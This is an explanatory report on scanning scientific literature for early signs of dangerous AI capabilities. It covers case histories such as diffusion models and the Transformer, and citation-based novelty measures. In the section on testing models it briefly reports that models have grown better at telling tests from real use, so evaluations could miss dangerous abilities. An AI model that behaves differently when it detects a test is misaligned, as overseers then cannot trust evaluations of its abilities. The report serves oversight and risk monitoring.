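# Detecting AI capability advances that arrive from distant scientific fields

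## What would a scanner for dangerous AI capabilities be looking for?

Horizon scanning is the systematic search of many sources for early signs of developments that could matter later. Health services use it to learn about new treatments before they reach patients, and conservation scientists use it to spot new threats to wildlife. A few organisations now scan for developments in artificial intelligence, mostly by watching new models, AI papers and test scores. But an advance can also start when a researcher combines existing AI methods with an idea from a distant field, such as statistical physics or neuroscience. The first sign of such an advance may appear in a journal that few people who worry about AI read.

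Scans follow much the same steps in every field. UK NSC (2022), the committee that advises the British government on medical screening, describes six. Scanners detect signals, filter out the irrelevant ones, rank the rest, assess those ranked highest, pass the results to decision-makers, and later check how the exercise turned out. Scientific literature is the most common source of signals, ahead of patents, industry contacts, conferences and the press. Scanners usually filter signals by judging their likely impact, novelty and plausibility. The method suits technologies that are two to 15 years away, because nearer ones are already in the news and predictions further ahead are guesswork.

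Scans are either issue-centred or exploratory. An issue-centred scan collects evidence on whether an already named topic is growing. Catching an advance from a distant field requires an exploratory scan, which looks for topics that nobody has named yet. Exploratory scans are much harder to automate, because most search tools need keywords, and choosing keywords requires some idea of the answer.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, publishes a scan that comes close to this subject. Its *AIxBio Horizon Scans* cover the meeting of AI and the life sciences every six months, drawing on published work and on 10 to 20 experts. They mostly cover the use of AI in biology, however, rather than ideas from biology that could advance AI. Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, describes how a team used Evo, a language model for DNA, to write 302 new versions of a virus that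 infects bacteria, 16 of which were viable. A scanner for ideas flowing into AI would have to search biology, physics and many other fields for work that AI researchers might one day use.

### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of nine such capabilities and covers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

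One dangerous capability is finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI rates this ability "Critical" when a model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them. Another is giving weapons advice. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes drawing the line at a model that could guide a non-expert through producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He also lists automating AI research, which harms nobody directly but could speed up the development of other abilities. The categories have stayed fairly stable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, along with manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy.

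All of these are abilities of a working system, not of a physics paper or an algorithm on a whiteboard. So a scanner that reads research can only look for precursors, which are loosely linked to the abilities themselves. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) traced AI progress to computing power, data and algorithms. A borrowed idea usually enters through the algorithms. It may let developers reach a known ability with less computing power, or make a new ability possible. According to the same document, average performance across many tasks rises fairly predictably as models grow, but performance on any specific real-world problem is much harder to predict. Someone who knew early on that an imported method worked would therefore still not know what it would be useful for.

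### From a distant field to a working model

A cross-field import is an idea, method or result that researchers take from another discipline and use in AI research. Its path to a dangerous capability has five stages. Image generators are a convenient example because they took roughly this path from statistical physics, though their harms are milder than a weapon's.

1. **A result appears in the source field.** Physicists worked out how ordered arrangements dissolve into disorder, as ink does in water. The trace is a paper in a physics journal, with citations from other physicists. Anyone with access to the journal can read it, and no one has a reason to file it under AI.

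2. **An AI paper uses the result for the first time.** In 2015 a group at Stanford and Berkeley trained a neural network to run such a process backwards, so that it turned noise into data step by step. Here the combination goes on the public record, in a reference list that mixes two literatures. But it is one paper among many thousands, and at this point its results are seldom impressive.

3. **Other researchers improve the method.** By 2020 a second Berkeley group had simplified the training and was producing images that could compete with the best rival techniques. The traces multiply at this stage: follow-up papers, citations, public code, scores on standard tests. Specialists notice, and an outsider who counts things can notice too.

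4. **A developer uses the method at large scale.** In 2022 companies trained such systems on enormous collections of captioned pictures. A big training run leaves marks in chip purchases, electricity use and spending. The method itself may leave no public mark at all if the company keeps it secret.

5. **A capability appears in a model.** The systems could now make realistic pictures of nearly anything on request. Fraud and fake intimate imagery followed, both of which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count among the well-documented misuses of AI. The traces are test results, and after release, incidents.

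Real cases are messier. Stages overlap, and a company that employs physicists could go from the first to the fourth without publishing a word.

Anyone can read the papers and code through the third stage, but after that most of the evidence is inside a few companies. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the leading developers are best placed to measure the early signs of automated AI research, such as the share of experiments that AI agents carry out. Outsiders have less detailed evidence. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of computing power, energy use and training costs, which can show that a large training run is under way but not which ideas went into it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without some duty on companies to report, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before government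 officials knew it existed.

A scanner that detects a capability only once the model is finished may leave only months before others can copy it. Teran notes that an open competitor to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, came out six months after the original. It had comparable abilities and needed a quarter of the computing power to train.

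### Watching research and testing models

Research monitoring covers the first three stages of this path, where the evidence is early and uncertain. Capability evaluation, which tests what a finished or partly trained model can do, covers the fifth. It comes late, but it examines the capability directly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the tester's question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish.

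Public warning of a dangerous capability can come less than four weeks before a model's release, as a 2026 case shows. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold.

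Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers test smaller experimental models before a big training run and repeat the tests at intervals during it. They also want outside researchers and independent auditors to run tests, since otherwise the only results would come from the developer. None of this testing can begin until someone has a model to test.

The evidence at stage five is stronger than a hunch about a physics paper, but it is still uncertain. Karnofsky points out that a model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be far from able to help an amateur build a weapon. Harder tests cost more and take longer. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. They also report that models have become better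 at telling a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Acting on research monitoring means acting early. A flag on a paper might therefore justify a small response, such as asking two specialists to read it or designing a test in advance, but it could hardly justify stopping a training run.

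### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whether flagging papers is worthwhile depends on some arithmetic. As an invented example, suppose researchers publish 10,000 papers a year that bring something into AI from another field, 20 of those papers later prove to matter, and a scanner flags 200 papers.

| | Proved to matter | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 192 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 9,788 | 9,800 |
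| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all candidates that the scanner should flag, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Precision is the share of flagged candidates that should have been flagged, here 8 in 200, or 4%. Recall is the share of candidates the scanner should flag that it does flag, here 8 in 20, or 40%. Lift is precision divided by the base rate. Here it is 4% divided by 0.2%, or 20, so a flagged paper is 20 times as likely to matter as one picked at random.

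A lift of 20 is a strong statistical result, but the person reading the flagged papers would still get 192 false alarms for 8 finds. At half a day per paper, reading all 200 would take 100 working days a year, and the scanner would miss 12 of the 20 papers it should find. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a scanner, because one that never flagged anything would be right about 99.8% of the papers.

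The four quantities depend on each other. Lift also equals recall divided by the share of papers flagged (40% divided by 2%), so at a fixed lift the scanner can find more only by flagging more. A low base rate limits the scanner most. If only 2 papers in 10,000 mattered and the lift stayed at 20, precision would drop to 0.4%, or one paper that matters in every 250 flagged. The scanner in the table, which flags 200 papers a year, would then find one about every 15 months.

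### Why citations, and what they leave out

To fill in the columns of such a table, someone has to decide which papers "proved to matter". Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, usually decide this by counting how often later papers cite the work. Each citation is a public record that another researcher found the paper worth mentioning. Databases hold these records for millions of papers going back decades, so anyone can apply a forecasting method to the papers of some past year, using only what was known then, and check the results against the citations that followed. Expert judgements of importance are slower and more expensive to collect, and experts disagree.

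No record tracks how dangerous a paper is, and citation counts are a poor substitute. Researchers cite a paper because they used its method, dispute it, need a reference for a standard fact, or want to acknowledge a colleague. A popular dataset of street signs can collect thousands of citations without posing any threat, while a technique that makes it much easier to find software flaws might collect very few if only a handful of people understand it or the company that uses it stops publishing. Citations also take years to build up, so they are more useful for grading a scanner afterwards than for running one. The filters in UK NSC's guide include impact, plausibility and novelty, but not citation counts.

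Most of the evidence on unusual combinations nevertheless concerns citations, because citations are what researchers have been able to measure. A study may show that papers mixing distant fields are cited more than others, but no citation database can show whether a much-cited paper will contribute to dangerous AI.

For a scanner of research papers to give useful warning, then, a whole chain of claims has to hold:

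- Imports from distant fields matter, in the sense that a fair share of important AI advances begin with one.
- They look unusual on paper, so that a computer can pick them out from reference lists, keywords or text.
- The unusualness predicts importance, and for this purpose importance has to include the potential for harm.
- It does so early enough, before the capability turns up in a model and ordinary testing would find it anyway.
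- The flags are few enough for people to check.

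## How often do AI advances come from distant fields?

The few researchers who have counted where AI research gets its ideas found that most come from AI itself and closely related fields. Some do come from distant fields. Physics, for example, contributed to image generators and to some of the early neural networks of the 1980s. Such examples make distant fields look like a larger source of progress than the counts suggest.

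### Diffusion models

*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) addressed an old problem with generative models in machine learning. These models learn how probable every possible picture is, so that a computer can generate new ones. A flexible formula can give any picture a score, but turning scores into probabilities means dividing by the sum of the scores of all possible pictures, which nobody can compute for realistic pictures. Simple formulas such as the bell curve avoid this calculation but fit real pictures badly.

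They got round it with an idea from nonequilibrium statistical physics, which studies systems on their way from one state to another. They took a picture and repeated one small step many times, shrinking each pixel value slightly and adding a little random noise. Each step is new value = √(1 − β) × old value + √β × noise, where β is a small number. After enough steps only noise remains, and its probabilities are easy to write down. They also used a mathematical result from 1949, which shows that if each step is small enough, the step backwards has the same bell-curve form as the step forwards. To turn noise into a picture, a neural network therefore only has to learn the centre and spread of each backward step, which is ordinary curve-fitting.

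"Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics" cites work ranging from Langevin's 1908 paper on random motion to neural network papers a few months old, but its ideas were closer to existing machine learning than its title suggests. Machine learning researchers had known a version of one of its central physics results, the Jarzynski equality of 1997, since 2001 as annealed importance sampling. Its training objective also resembled one that other AI groups were already using. The paper came out at a leading machine learning conference, so someone scanning for AI advances would have found it there without opening a physics journal.

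The results were unimpressive. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional spiral, handwritten digits, pictures of tree bark and a standard set of small photographs. According to *Semantic Image Synthesis via Diffusion Models* (2022), diffusion models were easy to define and train but could not produce high-quality pictures until 2020.

The revival took a second idea, which also drew on physics. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford trained a network to estimate in which direction to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. They then followed those directions using Langevin's equation for random motion. In June 2020, Ho, Jain and Abbeel showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that this method and the 2015 one were closely connected, which gave them a simpler way to train. Their network estimates the noise in a picture and is trained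 on the squared error of its estimate. On the same set of tiny photographs, it achieved the best score yet reported on a standard measure of realism. On larger pictures it roughly matched a leading generative adversarial network. In that technique, the dominant one at the time, one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

Improvements then came quickly. By October 2020, Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, had made generating pictures 10 to 50 times faster. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) achieved a similar speedup in a different way, and cites earlier uses of the method for audio. By August 2022, the uses listed in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) included restoring damaged pictures, editing them, and generating them from written descriptions.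 The method has since returned to the physical sciences, where *DiffSyn* (2025) uses it to plan how to synthesise materials.

The first competitive images came a little over five years after the idea was imported in 2015, and wide use came about two years after that. People who knew neural networks well did most of the work in between. Someone who flagged the 2015 paper at the time would have been right, but their only evidence would have been an interesting idea and some blurry images.

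### Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines

An older import, from physics, took longer and had a less clear outcome. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of simple on-off units using the mathematics of magnetic materials, in which each atom's magnetism affects the others. Every state of the network has an energy, which depends on the strengths of the connections between units. A unit switches whenever that lowers the energy, so the network moves towards the nearest low-energy state. If these low-energy states are stored memories, the network can recover a whole memory from a damaged version.

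In 1985 David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski introduced randomness with their Boltzmann machine, in which the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the state's energy and T is a temperature. Physicists use the same formula for particles in a gas. It let the network learn the pattern in a set of examples instead of only storing them. But it also required a sum over all possible states, which made training very slow. The diffusion researchers later faced the same obstacle. In 2002 Hinton found a shortcut called contrastive divergence, which Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues list among the approximations that ease the problem without removing it.

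In 2006 Hinton's group used stacks of simplified Boltzmann machines to train networks with many layers, which helped revive interest in deep learning. Within about six years most researchers had dropped these machines because direct training on faster chips worked better. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this line of work, although few current systems contain Hopfield networks or Boltzmann machines. It is hard to say how a scanner should score a case like this, because the borrowing from physics clearly mattered, but mostly by sustaining research on deep networks until another method worked.

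### The Transformer

The Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, instead came from work on machine translation. Around 2014 the best translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and compressed it into a single list of numbers, from which they produced the translation. They handled long sentences poorly. A group around Yoshua Bengio in Montreal let the network draw on the original sentence throughout the translation, giving every source word a weight and taking a weighted average for each new word. They called this attention, a term from psychology, but they developed the mechanism to fix a problem in translation systems. In 2017 a team mostly at Google dropped the word-by-word reading and built the whole network out of attention, creating the Transformer.

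The team's reference list supports the same conclusion. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, Fang and Evans (2025) classify citations by what else is cited with them. If a paper cites a work together with many later papers that build on it, the work is serving as a foundation, but if it cites the work without any of the surrounding literature, the work is probably being used as a detachable component. In the Transformer paper, the foundation is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes text one word at a time and has a built-in memory. A typical component is layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range. Both came from neural network research.

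*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. The Transformer paper is the most cited in its data, with more than 20,000 citations. It would not have met the criteria of a scanner that looked only for imports from distant fields.

### Counting what researchers say they borrowed

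Three histories are too few to show how common imports are. The largest count comes from *CHIMERA* (Sternlicht and Hope, 2025), a database of cases in which AI researchers describe combining ideas. The cases fall into two types. A blend joins two or more things into one method, as when archaeologists and programmers combine deep learning with expert knowledge to date ancient bronzes. An inspiration applies an idea from a source to a target, as when engineers model a team of exploring robots on dogs herding sheep. Diffusion models would count as an inspiration, since the 2015 abstract describes the idea as "inspired by non-equilibrium statistical physics".

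To build the database, two annotators with science doctorates marked up 580 abstracts, and an expert in language processing checked their work. Sternlicht and Hope used part of this material to train a language model to identify whether a combination of ideas was central to a paper and, if so, its type and the ideas involved. They ran the model on AI abstracts from 2019 to 2024, and a second model assigned each idea to a field.

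| Type | All | Interdisciplinary | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspirations | 9,578 | 5,182 | 54.1% |
| Blends | 18,586 | 1,792 | 9.6% |
| Total | 28,164 | 6,974 | 24.8% |

Researchers who build a method out of parts nearly always take the parts from their own discipline, but they look to other disciplines when they want an analogy. Inspirations make up a third of the database but three-quarters of its interdisciplinary cases.

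The model was about as good as a human at recognizing that an abstract described a combination. It scored 0.82 for precision and 0.76 for recall, against 0.79 and 0.80 when Sternlicht and Hope compared one annotator with the other. It was much worse at identifying the complete combination, scoring 0.60 and 0.37, against 0.79 and 0.57 for the humans. In a larger check, another language model judged 80.55% of 2,000 extracted examples correct. The appendix gives the number correct as 799, which would be 40%, but this is probably an error, since 80.55% of 2,000 is exactly 1,611.

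Random errors would leave the percentages in the table roughly unchanged, but some of the errors may not be random. The model had trouble with subtle wording. One import it missed was a method of training language models on human preferences, which takes its objective from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

Abstracts also leave things out. Sternlicht and Hope found that abstracts mention most combinations that are central to a paper. Abstracts are less likely to mention smaller borrowings. Fang and Evans searched the full text of about 3.2 million papers and found that authors mention a detachable component 1.31 times on average, compared with 1.59 times for a foundation. An author who borrows a formula from physics may give it one line in the methods section.

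Authors can overstate their debts as well. Cognitive science is the most frequent distant source in CHIMERA, and many AI papers describe their methods as imitating how people reason or see. Some of these researchers would probably have written the same program without the comparison. Papers also continue to credit a distant field long after its idea has entered machine learning. Ho and colleagues mention thermodynamics in their 2020 abstract, five years after the import. Borrowing that counts as interdisciplinary can also come from a nearby field, such as the mathematics of optimisation, which machine learning has relied on for decades. Only 25 of the 43,393 ideas in the database belong to statistical mechanics, the field behind both Boltzmann machines and diffusion models.

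### What AI papers cite

Reference lists include borrowings that authors don't point out. In *We are Who We Cite* (2023), Wahle, Ruas and colleagues examined 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They sorted the cited papers into 23 fields and computed a diversity index, the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields (1 − Σp², where p is each field's share of citations). The index is 0 if all citations go to one field and 0.5 if two fields share them equally.

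The study's headline result is that the citation diversity index for language processing fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. The 0.31 covers incoming citations, which show which fields cite language-processing papers. Outgoing citations are a better measure of ideas imported from other fields, and their index fell less, by 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, while the average over all fields rose by 0.08. The share of outgoing citations that went to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. This may be partly because the field grew, since a small young field has little of its own work to cite.

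Wahle and colleagues also found that, up to 2000, the papers language researchers cited most usually had more diverse references than other papers did. Between 2010 and 2020, the decade that produced the Transformer, the most-cited papers drew on fewer fields than the rest.

Language processing may not be typical. Li and colleagues compared five branches of AI using Shannon entropy, another measure that rises as a paper spreads its references more evenly over more disciplines. Machine learning, which develops general methods, scored about 1.9, and the other four scored about 1.5. Around 30% of machine learning's references went to statistical disciplines, including statistical physics. The scores hardly changed between 2000 and 2024, even in language processing, although Li and colleagues describe a growing reliance on outside disciplines in their abstract. Wahle and colleagues start 20 years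 earlier, use broader fields and pool all papers, so both results can be right.

The field labels may be misleading. Li and colleagues find that research on web search draws heavily on computational mechanics, a branch of engineering, but this probably reflects how their database classifies papers. Neither measure accounts for the distance between fields, so a reference to statistics, which machine learning uses routinely, adds as much diversity as a reference to zoology.

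### What made language models cheaper to train

None of these counts measures how much a borrowed idea contributed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) came closer in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where they studied which changes had made language models more efficient. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that figure by combining the gains from individual changes.

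They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system and measure the effect. In a small Transformer, they replaced modern components with older ones and recorded how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the modern components reduced computation by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for untested changes still left the total below a factor of 100.

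They looked for the missing gains in larger models. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million adjustable parameters, and measured the loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Above a minimum that no model can beat, the loss falls as a power of the computation. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. The Transformer's advantage, meaning how many times more computation the LSTM needs to reach the same loss, therefore grows as computation to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in computation nearly doubles it. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gives 352-fold.

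A Transformer without its main post-2017 improvements had almost the same exponent as a modern one, 0.089, so those improvements save roughly the same proportion at any size.

One other change depended on scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any increase in computing budget into a bigger model. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed with its Chinchilla model that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

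All the smaller improvements together contribute a further factor of 2.6, which brings the total savings to a factor of about 3,360. Because the savings multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms. By that measure, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes, including the Transformer, account for 88%.

The total is uncertain because the budgets of 2023 were far larger than those in the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve fixed to a measured point. But in every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried, most of the credit still went to the same two changes.

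Neither change came from a distant field. The Transformer came from work on machine translation, and the Chinchilla correction came from an AI company's own training runs. The second case does have a slight link to physics, because Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 recipe, is a theoretical physicist, and physicists often fit power laws to data. When a researcher brings a method from another field in this way, the paper's reference list may contain nothing unusual.

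But training efficiency is only one kind of advance. The analysis stops in 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning behind newer reasoning models, a technique with roots in the study of animal learning. It also leaves out instruction tuning, which made chatbots useful without making training more efficient. It excludes diffusion models because they mostly generate images. A similar study of new abilities might show that distant fields contributed more, but nobody seems to have done one.

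Because the benefit of an advance can depend on scale, early results are a poor filter for ideas from any field. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a transformative change may look modest in small experiments, and that some changes might even make small models worse. A scanner that ignored every import with weak first results would have missed diffusion models, but keeping them all would mean checking far more papers.

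### What a scanner could hope to catch

Famous cases make imports look more common and more successful than they are. People retell the story of diffusion models because the method worked, but nobody keeps a list of the physics ideas that had little effect on AI. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues cite one that never became a standard tool, a 1995 proposal to solve optimisation problems with the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a cloud of randomly moving particles spreads. Without a record of the failures, nobody can calculate the base rate or a scanner's precision.

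Li and colleagues provide a less selective sample by listing the five most-cited papers in each of their five branches of AI. Perhaps three of those 25 papers have visible roots in a distant field. They are a 2022 paper on making detailed pictures with diffusion models, a paper on finding good network designs by imitating evolution, and the original paper on generative adversarial networks, which treats training as a contest of the kind game theorists study. That is around 12%, though other readers might add or drop a paper. CHIMERA's 24.8% is better seen as an upper estimate, since it includes closely related fields and counts a passing analogy the same as a breakthrough.

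If the true share lies between those two figures, a scanner that found 40% of the important imports, like the hypothetical one in the table of hits and misses, would catch 5% to 10% of all important AI advances. Even that estimate is generous, because the diffusion paper on the list appeared two years after the method had been shown to work. To catch most of the other advances, a scanner would have to monitor AI research itself.

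## How is the unusualness of a combination measured?

A system that scans for ideas imported from distant fields needs a score that a computer can calculate for every new paper. Most such scores start from the reference list, where a borrowed idea often first appears publicly, but they define "unusual" differently. One score might count a paper as unusual because it combines sources that researchers have hardly ever cited together, and another because it draws evenly on several distant disciplines, even if people have been mixing them for decades.

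The explanations below use an invented paper with 20 references, 16 (80%) to machine learning journals and four (20%) to statistical physics journals. For simplicity, we assume all journals within a field behave alike.

### Atypicality

Atypicality measures how much less often researchers cite a paper's sources together than chance would predict. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) introduced the measure in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, using 17.9 million papers from the Web of Science, a large commercial database of research articles. The calculation has four steps.

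1. Pair every reference in a paper with every other and note which journals they come from. Then count how often each pair of journals occurs across all the papers of that year. The database covered 15,613 journals, which makes about 122 million possible pairs.

2. Find out what chance would produce. A computer swaps citations between papers at random, but keeps the number of references in each paper, the number of citations each paper receives and the ages of the works cited. Repeating this gives many randomised networks, each with its own count for every journal pair.

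3. For each pair, compute z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation. The expected count is the average over the randomised networks, and the standard deviation is how much the count varies between them. A negative z means that researchers cite the two journals together less often than chance would predict.

4. Take two numbers from each paper's list of z scores. The median describes its typical combinations, and the 10th percentile describes its more unusual ones.

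In 1980, for example, the organic chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

The invented paper's 20 references make 190 pairs: 120 within machine learning, 6 within physics and 64 across the two fields. Suppose researchers cited a machine learning journal together with a physics journal 40 times that year, while the randomised networks averaged 70 with a standard deviation of 10. The cross-field pairs have a z of (40 − 70) / 10 = −3. If z is 40 for pairs within machine learning and 50 for pairs within physics, the cross-field pairs fill the lowest third of the list. The 10th percentile is −3 and the median is 40, so the paper is mostly conventional with some atypical combinations.

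Uzzi and colleagues found that 40.7% of papers in the 1990s had a 10th percentile below zero, so a scanner with that threshold would flag about two papers in five. Only 2.67% had a median below zero.

The 10th percentile can also miss a small import from a distant field. A single distant reference in a list of n appears in 2/n of the pairs. In a list of 40 that is 5%, so the 10th percentile still falls among the ordinary pairs and the score hardly changes. The list would need three physics papers for the 10th percentile to fall among the cross-field pairs, whereas a list of ten would need only one.

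Pelletier and Wirtz (2022) note in *Novelpy*, their guide to a software package for such measures, that the calculation needs only one year of data. It takes a lot of computing, but they also describe a version that needs less because it replaces the randomised networks with a formula. In that version, the expected count is the number of pairs that include the first journal, times the number that include the second, divided by the total number of pairs.

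However, the one year of data has to be complete, so a paper published in January can't be scored for about 12 months, plus the time the database takes to add the last papers. By then the counts may include papers that copied its combination. A scanner could avoid the delay by using the previous year's counts. A retrospective test should also use those counts if it is meant to show what somebody could have known in January.

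### First-time combinations

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined research articles published in 2001 and counted only the journal pairs that no earlier paper in the database had cited together since 1980. They gave more weight to pairs of journals that were further apart, since a first pairing of two chemistry journals is not very unusual.

In this measure, each journal has a profile that lists how often papers from the previous three years cited it together with every other journal. The distance between two journals is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their profiles. The similarity is 1 if the profiles have the same proportions and 0 if they have no journal in common. A paper's score is the sum of the distances over its new journal pairs.

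They illustrate this with two journals that have never appeared together. Papers have cited the first journal three times with journal 3 and five times with journal 5. They have cited the second journal six times with journal 3, twice with journal 4 and three times with journal 5. If these were the only journals, the cosine would be (3×6 + 5×3) / (√34 × √49), or 0.81. The new pair would add only 0.19 to a paper's score, because the two journals have already been cited with mostly the same other journals.

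Of the scorable articles, 89% contained no new pair. The invented paper would also score zero, because researchers had already cited its two kinds of journal together.

To keep out trivial pairs, Wang and colleagues dropped the least-cited half of all journals and counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) required five uses. The reuse rule delays the final score until three years after publication. It also makes retrospective tests too favourable, because a combination that others reuse is more likely to come from a paper that mattered. Without the rule, a scanner could score each paper on the day it appears, but it would flag more trivial pairs.

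Part of the showcase example's high score probably comes from the newness of one journal it cites. In 2004 Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann put a slicing tool inside an electron microscope so that it could photograph brain tissue layer by layer. Their paper cites 19 journals, which form 171 pairs, nine of them new. Its score of 5.79 put it in the top 1% of its field, but all nine new pairs involve *Nature Materials*, which had existed only since 2002. Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020) point out in *New and atypical combinations* that a new specialised journal produces new pairs even when its subject is old.

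### Rao–Stirling diversity

Interdisciplinarity has three parts, which *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* calls variety, balance and disparity. Variety is the number of disciplines a paper draws on, balance is how evenly it draws on them, and disparity is how different they are. Rao–Stirling diversity puts them into one formula, which *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) takes from a 2007 paper by Stirling:

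Δ = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of references that go to field i, dᵢⱼ is the distance between fields i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum covers every pair of different fields in both orders. If all the distances were 1, the sum would equal the diversity index that Wahle and colleagues used for papers on language processing, which is the chance that two references picked at random belong to different fields.

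For the invented paper, that chance is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the distance between machine learning and statistical physics is 0.9, the paper's Rao–Stirling diversity is 0.32 × 0.9 ≈ 0.29.

A second paper might divide its references equally between machine learning and statistics, with a distance of 0.6. It would score 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, slightly more than the first, because its better balance makes up for the shorter distance. Yet machine learning researchers routinely cite statisticians. *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) objects to this kind of mixing of balance and distance. The formula has only two factors, the product of the shares and the distance, so it cannot represent three properties separately.

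Anyone with a paper's reference list, a field label for each reference and a table of distances between fields can compute the score on the day of publication. The formula does not include how often researchers have combined the fields before, so the score measures breadth and does not directly measure novelty.

### Surprisal

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) measures unusualness with a model that predicts which combinations will appear the following year. It scores each new paper by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the paper's combination, so an unlikely combination gets a high score.

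The model represents each paper as a set of items. One version uses the paper's keywords to score its content novelty, and the other uses the journals and conferences it cites to score its context novelty. The model is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of items, so it handles the whole set at once instead of breaking it into pairs.

Each item i has a list of probabilities θ, one for each of a number of hidden themes, which add up to 1. Nobody names the themes in advance, but they turn out to resemble scientific fields. The proximity of a combination is

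Σ over themes d of (θ₁d × θ₂d × … for all items in the set)

A combination's proximity is the chance that all its items would land on the same theme if a theme were drawn at random for each item according to that item's own probabilities, θ. Each item also has a salience, r, which reflects how much researchers already use it. The expected number of papers with a given combination is its proximity multiplied by the salience of every item in it. A computer adjusts all the θ and r values until these expectations fit the papers published up to a given year, then applies the fitted model to the next year's papers.

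The surprisal score is −log(proximity) and leaves out salience. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026), which uses the same score, explains why. Two obscure journals from the same field seldom appear together, but only because few people cite either, and this rarity should not make a paper surprising.

Suppose there are only two themes. A machine learning journal has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and a physics journal has 0.10 and 0.90. Their proximity is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14, and the surprisal is −ln 0.14 = 1.97. Two such machine learning journals would have a proximity of 0.905 and a surprisal of 0.10.

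The split between 80% and 20% does not affect the surprisal, because a set contains each journal only once. A paper with a single physics reference would get the same score, which makes surprisal better than the 10th percentile at detecting small borrowings. But each added journal multiplies the products by numbers no greater than 1, so a longer list can raise the surprisal but never lower it. Comparisons are therefore fair only between papers that cite a similar number of journals.

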